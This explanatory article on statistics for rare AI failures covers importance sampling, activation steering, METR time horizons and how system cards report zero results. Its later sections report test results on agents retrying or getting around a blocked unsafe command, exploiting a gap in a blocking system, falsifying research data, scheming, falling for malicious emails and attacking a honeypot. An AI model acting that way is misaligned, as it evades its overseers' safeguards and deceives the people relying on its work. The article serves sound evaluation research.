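The direct count was five failures in 50,000 answers, or 0.010%. For the earlier version, the estimate from the same batch is 0.088 × exp(−0.61 × 4.3), or 0.64%, and the direct count was 25 failures in 5,824 answers, or 0.43%. The estimates imply that the two extra steps of training cut the failure rate 74-fold, and the counts imply 43-fold. Five failures are compatible with any rate from 0.003% to 0.023%, so the true reduction could still be 74-fold. Testing the later version directly with 1,024 answers would have produced no failures 90% of the time.

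### Reweighting the same failures

Importance sampling is an alternative that uses the same batch but no line. Each failing answer counts in proportion to how likely the real model is to give it, compared with the amplified model:

weight = *p*_β(answer) / *p*_α\*(answer)

The estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of answers in the batch. If the real model is a thousand times less likely than the amplified model to give an answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure, so 90 such failures in 1,024 answers give a rate of 0.0088%. Over many batches, these estimates average out to the true rate whatever the shape of the curve, as long as the amplified model can produce every failure that the real one can.

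The estimate from a single batch can still be badly wrong. Suppose the real model has a kind of failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, and amplification leaves its probability unchanged. About nine in ten batches of 1,024 answers will not contain this failure, so their estimates will leave it out. In most of the others it will appear once with a weight of 1, which alone puts the estimate at 1 in 1,024, about ten times too high.

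Something like this probably happened in the YAML task, where the importance sampling estimate for the later version was 11 times the direct count. In all five failures in the direct count, the code read the file safely but did not catch the error that a malicious file triggers, so these failures did not show that the file could run code. The fine-tuning had trained only the choice of how to read the file, so reversing it should mainly produce code that reads the file unsafely.

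If so, the extrapolated figure of 0.0087% is for a different failure from the one counted directly, and its accuracy is partly luck. At that rate, there would be about four unsafe readings in the 50,000 answers, but there were none. After a ninth step of training, the direct count was eight failures in 100,000, again all of the harmless kind, and the extrapolated estimate was eight times too low.

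The next table gives both kinds of estimate as multiples of the direct count for six of the 12 results on whole functions. *Coverage* is the share of failing programs in the direct count that also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Task and version | Direct count | Coverage | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| YAML, step 8 | 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
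| YAML, step 9 | 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Encryption, earlier | 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Key size, later | 0.009% | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| Search patterns, later | 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Importance sampling is usually the better choice when coverage is high. If coverage is low, its estimate can be off by a factor of 77, as it was for encryption, while the extrapolated line may still continue in the right direction. However, a developer can learn the coverage only from the large direct count that importance sampling is supposed to replace.

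Amplifying further produces more failures, but not necessarily the ones that contribute most to the estimate. When Reichherzer and colleagues sampled three units of α beyond the usual point, the median error of importance sampling was only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a slightly lower setting, a single failing answer had supplied 99% of that estimate, and it never appeared in the samples taken at the higher setting.

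### Forty-one comparisons with direct counts

In 37 of 41 comparisons, the extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Short expressions, like the secret-token comparison, account for 29 of the 41, and whole functions account for the other 12. Each estimate uses a batch of 1,024 labelled answers, and two versions of a model often share a batch. The table also includes a form of importance sampling that uses a labelled pilot to choose the measuring point.

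| Method | Median error, short expressions | Median error, whole functions | Labelled answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.39 | 21,500 |
| Importance sampling, same batches | 1.35 | 1.30 | 21,500 |
| Importance sampling with a pilot | 1.19 | 1.42 | 76,800 |

An error of 1.36 means that a typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.36 in either direction. The medians don't reflect the large misses on whole functions, where extrapolation was much more consistent than either form of importance sampling. Extrapolation also had a lower median error than logit-path extrapolation (1.35 versus 2.11) on 32 of the short-expression targets, with equal numbers of labels.

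Direct testing with 1,024 answers per target would have given the developer much less information. In a wider set of 49 short-expression targets, it found no failures for 30, while extrapolation from 64 labelled answers estimated the failure rate to within a factor of three for 35. Extrapolation reduces computing less than it reduces labelling, because the unlabelled scans brought the total for the 41 comparisons to about 69,000 answers.

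The comparisons cover only targets with at least five failures in the direct count, and Reichherzer and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe only the targets they could resolve. The cut-off excluded eight short-expression targets with a count of zero. Those counts couldn't have confirmed an estimate, but they could have shown that one was far too high. The cut-off also favours targets whose counts came out high by chance, which makes the estimates look slightly too low. Nobody has checked the method on failures too rare to count, which are the ones a developer would most need it for.

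The method now gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified answers fail. Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after counting failures directly for a task in which 698 of 1,024 amplified answers had failed and the line overestimated the two versions' failure rates by factors of 11 and 71. The rule makes sense, since the curve must flatten at high rates, but with that task included the record would be 37 of 43.

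The method also requires the token probabilities of both models, which outside testers can usually get only for models with public weights. The developer must define the failure and have a reliable test for it in advance, and fine-tuning must have changed the failure's probability enough that reversing the change makes it common. A failure that nobody trained against may never become common this way. So far the evidence comes from one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Each estimate applies to only one prompt, so a developer who wants to know the risk over many queries still has to forecast how it varies between them.

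### Steering the model or searching the questions

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling without training a second model. They average a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations while the model writes. This technique, called activation steering, makes harmful answers more common. Steering too strongly produces answers that the original model would almost never give, so they also blend in the original model's token probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose one combination of settings using a tenth of the queries.

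The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per query but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Reichherzer and colleagues suggest that steering may also produce failures that reversing a fine-tuning rarely produces.

However, Angell and colleagues left out of this comparison any query that gave no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples. Their estimates for such queries can be extremely low, such as five in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, which is far too low to check by counting harmful answers directly. That estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the steered model produced only harmful answers that Phi-4 would hardly ever give and missed a more likely kind.

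The search methods that Wu and Hilton tested often give an estimated probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu instead work in stages on the model's internal activations. Their method starts with a population of typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats until some produce it. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the estimated probability, much as the milestone method multiplies success rates. The copies follow a curve fitted to typical activations, so a poor fit makes the estimate unreliable.

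*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* keeps the model fixed and changes the questions. Five nines means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that failure rate with a standard error one-tenth its size takes ten million ordinary samples. The study draws about 100,000 questions from each of its mathematics templates, varying the names and numbers, and counts a failure when the most common of the model's several answers to a question is wrong.

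These failures cluster on particular values. On one template, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when one number in the question was 35. The sampling procedure starts by choosing all values equally often, then shifts towards those that appear in failures. Failures count for less on questions that the procedure has made more common, as in importance sampling over answers. The procedure cut the number of model runs needed by a factor of 156 on that template, but by a factor of only 16 for another model on a different template. It also showed that two models with more than 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on the same template.

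The method works through an ordinary interface, without the model's token probabilities, because the testers choose the questions and know exactly how often each should appear. But they need a complete list of the possible questions, which exists for a mathematics template but not for the requests people send to a chatbot. They also need some failures to start with, because the procedure uses failures to adjust its sampling and continues unchanged after a round that finds none. The study reports no failure-rate estimates for model-template combinations with too few failures.

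## METR's time horizons beyond its longest tasks

AI agents now pass so many of the tasks in a widely used test by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that there are few failures left from which to estimate their limits. METR gives agents software tasks of different lengths and estimates each agent's *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, which is the time humans take to complete tasks that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

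Breaking into a company's network may take skilled people days or weeks. A developer therefore has some reason to think a model with a one-hour time horizon could not do this alone, but loses that reason if the horizon reaches a week. The speed of growth also matters because it affects how long developers have to prepare safeguards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that the company reaches when AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The chart of time horizons against release dates also has a large audience outside the field. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs that the boom is slowing.

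The chart involves two extrapolations, from the tested tasks to longer ones and from past models to future ones.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR pays professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until autumn 2026, it had no valid timings and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, the same kind as in the Challenger analysis but with the logarithm of task length in place of temperature. The probability *p* that the agent completes a task of length *t* is

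*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate *q* follows from the same two numbers:

*h* × ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^(1/*β*)

METR fits the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR weights each task in a family of *m* tasks by 1/√*m* to keep large families from dominating the fit.

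When a model has a 50% success rate, its chance of success usually varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon METR initially estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts at the same tasks therefore add much less information than new tasks would, as with repeated safety prompts.

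### A model that passes everything

The fit needs some failures to give a finite estimate of the horizon. Suppose an agent attempts 30 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and the slope is known to be 1. The odds of success at length *t* are then *h*/*t*, where *h* is the horizon, so the best estimate of *h* is 16 hours multiplied by the ratio of passes to failures.

| Passes | Failures | Best estimate of the 50% horizon |
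|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3 | 144 hours |
| 28 | 2 | 224 hours |
| 29 | 1 | 464 hours |
| 30 | 0 | none |

Each failure removed from the record raises the estimate further, and removing the last one means dividing by zero. The estimate also has no finite value when the tasks vary in length and the slope is unknown. If the agent passes every task, the probability of its record is the product of 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*) over all the tasks. For any positive slope *β*, raising the horizon *h* raises every factor. A longer horizon therefore always fits better, so no finite horizon is the best estimate.

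A perfect record still supports a lower bound on the time horizon. If a model passes all 30 of 30 independent 16-hour tasks, its success rate at that length is above 90%, with 95% confidence, so its 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours. How much longer depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, which can't be estimated from a perfect record.

A different problem arises when an agent passes every task up to eight hours and fails every longer one. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical drop, which fits equally well anywhere between the longest task the agent passed and the shortest it failed.

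### Reaching the end of the suite

The strongest models came close enough to a perfect record on METR's suite for the time horizon estimates to become unstable. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the rest were estimated. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly exhausted the new suite as well.

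The first two rows below are from January, before a correction that METR made in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR gets these intervals by refitting the curve many times to random selections of its task families, tasks and attempts. Some selections contain few of the long tasks that a model failed, and those give very long horizons. The upper ends for the last two models lie well beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks. When it added the Mythos result on 8 May 2026, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

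Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was double that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether this was real acceleration or a statistical artefact. The April 2026 critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that METR would be unable to show that Mythos was significantly better than Opus 4.6. The interval for Mythos turned out to lie entirely within the one for Opus 4.6.

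That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher explained that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share. METR can therefore rank two models more reliably than it can measure either one's horizon. But the researcher conceded the main point, that the suite could not accurately measure the horizon of Opus 4.6.

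### How failures on short tasks lengthen the horizon

In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much its estimates depend on statistical choices. The analysis began with a mistake in the fitting software, which had penalised steep slopes, a common technique called regularisation, and so made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve pivots around the middle of the data, so it falls below the true one on short tasks and stays above it on long ones. For the strongest models, the 50% point lies towards the long end, so the penalty had made their estimated horizons too long. Correcting the mistake on 3 March cut recent horizons by up to 20%.

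Real failures on easy tasks have the same effect as the penalty. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to just over two hours.

This happens because the fit punishes surprises. If the curve gives a task a 99.9% chance of success and the agent fails it, that one result makes the whole record a thousand times less probable. A failure on a task with even odds only halves it, so the surprising failure counts for as much as ten coin tosses. Software can reduce the surprise by flattening the curve, which makes failures on short tasks more likely. But a flatter curve also falls more slowly at the long end. The published horizons imply roughly these success rates:

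| Task length | Opus 4.6, actual results | Short-task failures replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% | 6% |

The two curves cross at between five and six hours. Many tasks are shorter than that and only a few are longer, with none past 30 hours to lower the flatter curve. METR found a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon fails many longer tasks, and those failures determine the position of its curve.

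Because the curve is flat, any other error in the success rate also has a larger effect on the horizon. On the curve for the actual results, a change of five percentage points in the success rate near the 50% mark changes the horizon by a factor of 1.4.

### Other reasonable curves

METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One assumed that a model fails at least one in 200 of even the easiest tasks, others used curves that approach 100% success more slowly, and one was a rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two.

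METR also compared how well the curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted them best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours. This is a good reason to prefer that curve for tasks like those in the suite, but a much weaker reason to prefer it for 60-hour tasks, since the tasks in the left-out families were no longer than the others.

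Nguyen and Fithian went further and dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, again using one shape for all models, and got better predictions. Difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR had enough short tasks to reveal that flat stretch, but a curve fitted to the old suite could not show whether difficulty flattens again or changes abruptly beyond 30 hours.

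Changing the tasks or their lengths moves the estimate about as much as changing the curve. About 15% of the tasks were public, and removing them cut Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of public machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 passed every time and its predecessor had never passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

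The task lengths are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate this inflation, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon grew, and extended that trend back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. But the correction is itself an extrapolation, and METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

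Most of these alternatives lower the 50% horizon, and nearly all give estimates within the published interval. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The interval captures only part of that uncertainty, because it comes from refitting the curve to selections of tasks from one suite, which cannot show how a different kind of task would change the estimate.

### Why the curve cannot give a 99% horizon

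An agent that fails half the time is little use for work where mistakes have serious consequences. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the Mythos result uses a low bar of 50% success and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. He adds that the old suite can still measure improvement at higher success rates, since models are far from 80% on its hardest tasks.

The formula gives a 99% horizon for any fitted model. For Opus 4.6, the curve fitted to the actual results puts it at 19 seconds. Replacing the handful of short-task failures raises it to nearly four minutes, about 12 times as long, while the same change moved the 50% horizon by a quarter. The curve has only two parameters, and METR's data determine them mainly from tasks where success is far from certain.

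A direct measurement would need many more tasks. In a January 2026 METR note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The whole suite had only 228. The rule of three also gives 300 for a failure rate of 1%. If the 300 tasks were too similar, they might all miss the kind of task the agent fails.

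The scoring would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken or wrongly marked, even a flawless agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Marcus is right that higher success rates leave room for measurement, but those measurements depend on short, easy tasks, where a few scoring errors can outnumber the agent's true failures.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is weak support because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% trend is not an independent check on the 50% trend.

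### From past models to future ones

The second extrapolation starts with each model's estimated horizon and release date. If horizons double every *D* months, a horizon of *h*₀ today becomes

*h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*D*)

after *m* months. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise the way METR estimates individual horizons, do not dispute the exponential growth. Release dates play no part in fitting the success curves, so the method does not build the trend in.

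The METR author defends this trend much more firmly than any single horizon. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours. Over that range, an error that doubles every estimate raises the trend line without changing its slope, so a forecast date shifts by only one doubling time. The defence is weaker if the errors grow with task length. Most of the longest tasks have no human timings, and the author reports a colleague's warning that METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025.

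Changing the tasks has already altered the recent trend. These are the doubling times in days from the suites before and after January 2026:

| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR had no new results for the oldest models, so the first row reuses their old horizons. In the other rows, the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the line steeper. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty.

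### Exponential, faster or levelling off

METR defends the exponential curve because it fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It rejects a curve that levels off because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence that there is none. The doubling times in the table above also vary between periods, which is awkward for a single exponential because its doubling time would be constant.

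The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do anything a person can do would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. The METR author thinks this is a good argument but that the forecasts based on it are fragile. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing one parameter that sets how quickly the doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

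To illustrate the sensitivity, suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. Each later doubling could then take 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Horizon reached | Doublings speed up | Constant | Doublings slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
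| Ten working years | 22 months | 32 months | 49 months |

The horizon becomes infinite only in the first column, after 36 months. But the three forecasts of when it will reach a working month are within a month of one another, so progress over the next half-year would do little to distinguish them.

Very long horizons also lack a clear meaning. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, and none of the tasks used to measure the original trend did. The METR author thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

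### How earlier projections have fared

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at 59 minutes. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that METR projected models would reach a horizon of 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

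If time horizons had doubled every seven months from early 2025, they would have reached about eight hours by November 2026, a fifth of a 40-hour week. Doubling every four months would have brought them to about 37 hours. The long-run trend that METR stressed was therefore too slow, and the shorter, noisier trend of recent models came closer. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 167 hours around July 2027. Even if they slowed to doubling every seven months, they would reach 167 hours in early 2028, before METR's projected range begins.

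Forecasts that growth would speed up or slow down have a mixed record. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January suite, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. That doubling time is about 20 days longer than the 89 days METR measured in January for models since 2024, but the January change of suite shifted that estimate by 20 days.

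*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a faster-than-exponential projection that reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a reader's comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the projection. The commenter was right that no model would reach four hours by December, as Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes in February 2026. But Mythos Preview reached four hours within months, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, so the projection was too early by much less than it had seemed in August.

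### Whether the trend carries over to real work

Critics also doubt that the trend applies to anything outside the test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Software scores every task in the original suite, few of the tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves other people. METR acknowledges all three limits. It has also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen.

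Naam compares the trend with records from inside AI companies. At 80% success, agents managed research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam derived these estimates from a broader index of AI capability that has tended to rise along with the horizon, so they are not METR measurements. The units also differ, because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That could explain much of the gap but not all of it.

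A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, since dividing every horizon by 30 leaves the doubling time unchanged. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also shows fast progress. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research at two or three hours in October, when the best models were completing week-long tasks in METR's suite.

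In its November update, METR also tested models on work that software cannot score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. How strongly this counts against the models depends on how many designs there were and how many of the researchers' own first drafts would have passed.

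## Reporting zero and near-zero results in system cards

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, often omit the number of trials behind a result. Much of the problem is in the reporting, because developers usually have these numbers already.

### Zeros in published reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model has just blocked one of the agent's commands as unsafe. A run counts as a failure if the agent retries the command or looks for a way around the block. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. OpenAI confirms that Astra made no attempts but doesn't give the number of runs. Sol exploited a gap in the blocking system in 0.3% of its runs, so it must have had at least 286 runs, because one event in fewer runs would round to more than 0.3%. If Astra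 had at least as many, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at most 1.04%.

Elsewhere, the card gives Astra's rates for several kinds of harm in simulated office work as 0.0%, again without counts. These rates may not be exactly zero, because one event in more than 2,000 runs would also round to 0.0%. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs without instructions about when to ask the user for approval, and in 0.3% of runs with them. Those instructions should make the model safer, so the difference is probably due to chance, and the true rate could well be 0.3% in both cases.

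Other zero results include the number of trials. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of an o4-mini model trained against scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). OpenAI also reports several zeros for its dots, always-on agents powered by Astra. The next table adds the missing bounds, and one for the 13 complete attacks that Gemini 3 Pro failed to carry out.

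| Test | Result | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, misgrading | None in 2,800 runs | 0.11% of runs |
| Astra, most severe misbehaviour in simulated coding | None in 54,218 tasks | 0.0055% of tasks |
| Astra, falsified data after a warning about the harm | None in 20,000 runs | 0.015% of runs |
| Dots, malicious emails | None in 100 sessions with 16,600 attack emails | 2.95% of sessions, or 0.018% of emails |
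| Dots, misleading hints | "0.00%" of 151 tasks | 1.96% of tasks |
| Dots, permission changed during a task | None in 17 cases | 16% of cases |
| Gemini 3 Pro, complete attacks | None of 13 challenges solved | 21% of challenges |

OpenAI reports 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but its text gives none for these zeros. The two decimals in "0.00%" suggest more precision than 151 tasks can provide, since a single failure would have raised the rate to 0.66%.

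All these bounds assume independent trials and perfect detection. The evaluation company Apollo Research's falsified-data test repeats one simulated research task, so its bound applies only to that task. Without the warning, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. In the coding simulation, an AI monitor looks for misbehaviour. If it caught only half of the most severe cases, that simulation's bound would double to 0.011%.

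The two bounds for malicious emails differ by a factor of about 160 because one counts each session as a trial and the other counts each malicious email. Each session delivered 500 emails to the agent, 166 of them attacks. Suppose 2.95% of sessions begin in a state where the agent would fall for any attack. There would still be a 5% chance that all 100 sessions were clean, and a user who received one malicious email would face a risk of 2.95%, not 0.018%. The lower figure is right only if the agent's responses to different emails are independent.

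In July 2026, Kaur published a preliminary review of nine reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The reports gave an exact numerator and denominator for only one harm rate, presumably the four in 328 prompts on the Claude 2 card. None of the reports described the dependence between trials. But they date from 2023 to May 2025, and the Astra card gives exact counts for several results, including 34 serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks and two out-of-scope attacks in 500 runs by AISI. It still gives other results only as percentages.

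OpenAI also revised the card six days after publication to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. That warning is correct, but without counts a reader can't tell how strong the evidence is even for the setting tested.

### What to report with a zero

A useful report of a zero needs seven pieces of information. The last column below rewrites OpenAI's result for malicious emails in this form.

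| What to report | Why it matters | Entry for the email test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counts in one trial unit | A percentage can hide a small sample | 0 of 100 sessions, each with 166 attacks among 500 emails |
| Upper bound | It gives the rates that the test could have missed | 2.95% of sessions, at 95% confidence |
| Dependence between trials | Related trials carry less information | Emails in a session share a context, so there are not 16,600 independent trials |
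| Tested conditions | The bound applies only to them | Simulated inbox, with attacks by an automated attacker that knew the agent's rules |
| Excluded runs | Exclusions can remove failures | 100 "valid" sessions; number of invalid ones not given |
| Model and test version | A change in either can change the rate | GPT-6 Astra running as a dot, September 2026; exact version not given |
| Tolerance set beforehand | A tolerance chosen afterwards can make any result a pass | Not given |

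Even a small update to a test can affect its results. OpenAI slightly revised its blocked-command test in September, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3%. Some of that increase may be chance, but a reader who compared Astra's result on one version with Sol's on the other could mistake a change in the test for a difference between the models. Apollo's results have a related limit because it tested a "near-final" version of Astra, which may differ from the one OpenAI released.

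A tolerance is the highest event rate that the developer will accept. Developers who set it before testing can check whether the planned test is large enough to pass. *SafeRestore* (2026), a study of software that repairs industrial images, calculates that a tolerance of 5% requires at least 59 trials if no events occur, 93 if one occurs and 124 if two occur. For one measure, the study needed at least 19 images even with no events, but had only 10 to 13. It therefore described the result without certifying anything, which is sensible when a test could not have passed.

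*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, the September 2026 protocol, illustrates most of this. It had no false admissions among 20 components, meaning that it never consistently detected a fault in a component where the researchers had planted none. The upper bound on the false admission rate was 13.9%, within the preset tolerance of 20%, but one false admission would have raised the bound to 21.6% and the test would have failed.

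The researchers simulated 3,456,000 episodes but counted components, rather than episodes, as independent trials because results from the same component are related. They planned to test 24 components under three levels of demand, for a total of 72 combinations. Seventeen produced too little data and another failed a later check, so the researchers reported these 18 as abstentions instead of passes. A tolerance of 20% is far too loose for a dangerous failure, and the researchers present it as suitable only for this experiment.

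The same study shows why results from different test conditions should stay separate. Its alarm for changes in demand went off in none of the 15 fault-free batches at the demand level it was calibrated for, and in 29 of the 30 fault-free batches at other levels, where demand really had changed. Pooling all 45 batches gives an apparent false-alarm rate of 64%, which doesn't describe how the alarm behaved in either condition.

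### Excluded runs and overturned flags

Testers can reasonably exclude runs that break for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a lost network connection. But if an agent deletes a file that the test software needs, the run may crash and look invalid when it should count as a failure. Testers should therefore write their rule for excluding runs before seeing the results, and publish how many runs it removed.

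Suppose the email test had five invalid sessions besides its 100 valid ones. If an attack had succeeded in all five, the upper bound would be almost 10% instead of 2.95%. This worst case is probably far too pessimistic, but readers can judge that only if they know how many sessions were excluded and why.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of language models as observers, keeps a record of every excluded run but leaves these runs out of every denominator. It lists 11 occasions on which the researchers excluded data. It also accounts for all 52,988 requests sent to the models, of which 52,574 received a response, 413 failed in transmission and one has no recorded outcome. The study notes that this total is not a sample size.

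Changing a result after review has a similar effect to excluding it. In the tests of dots, an automated grader flagged one run for trying to get around a block and another for attacking a honeypot, a planted target that the agent had no permission to attack. Human reviewers judged both flags mistaken. They may well have been right, but if reviewers check only flagged runs, their corrections can only lower the failure count. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs too would help estimate how many failures the grader misses. The reviewers should not know which runs the grader flagged.

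### Checking results as they arrive

A 95% bound normally assumes that the testers chose the number of trials in advance. If they keep checking and stop as soon as the result looks good, they are more likely to get a pass by chance.

Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 1%. A model passes a test of 299 trials if it has no failures. If there is a failure, the developer extends the test to 473 trials and allows one failure, then to 628 trials and allows two, then to 773 and allows three. Each of these tests would be valid alone, because a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass it slightly less than 5% of the time. With all four chances, the same model passes 10.7% of the time.

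The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials. Another is an *anytime-valid* bound, which allows for checking after every trial. The idea behind it is a betting game. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the event rate is below *u*. Each trial multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + *λ*(*u* − *X*)

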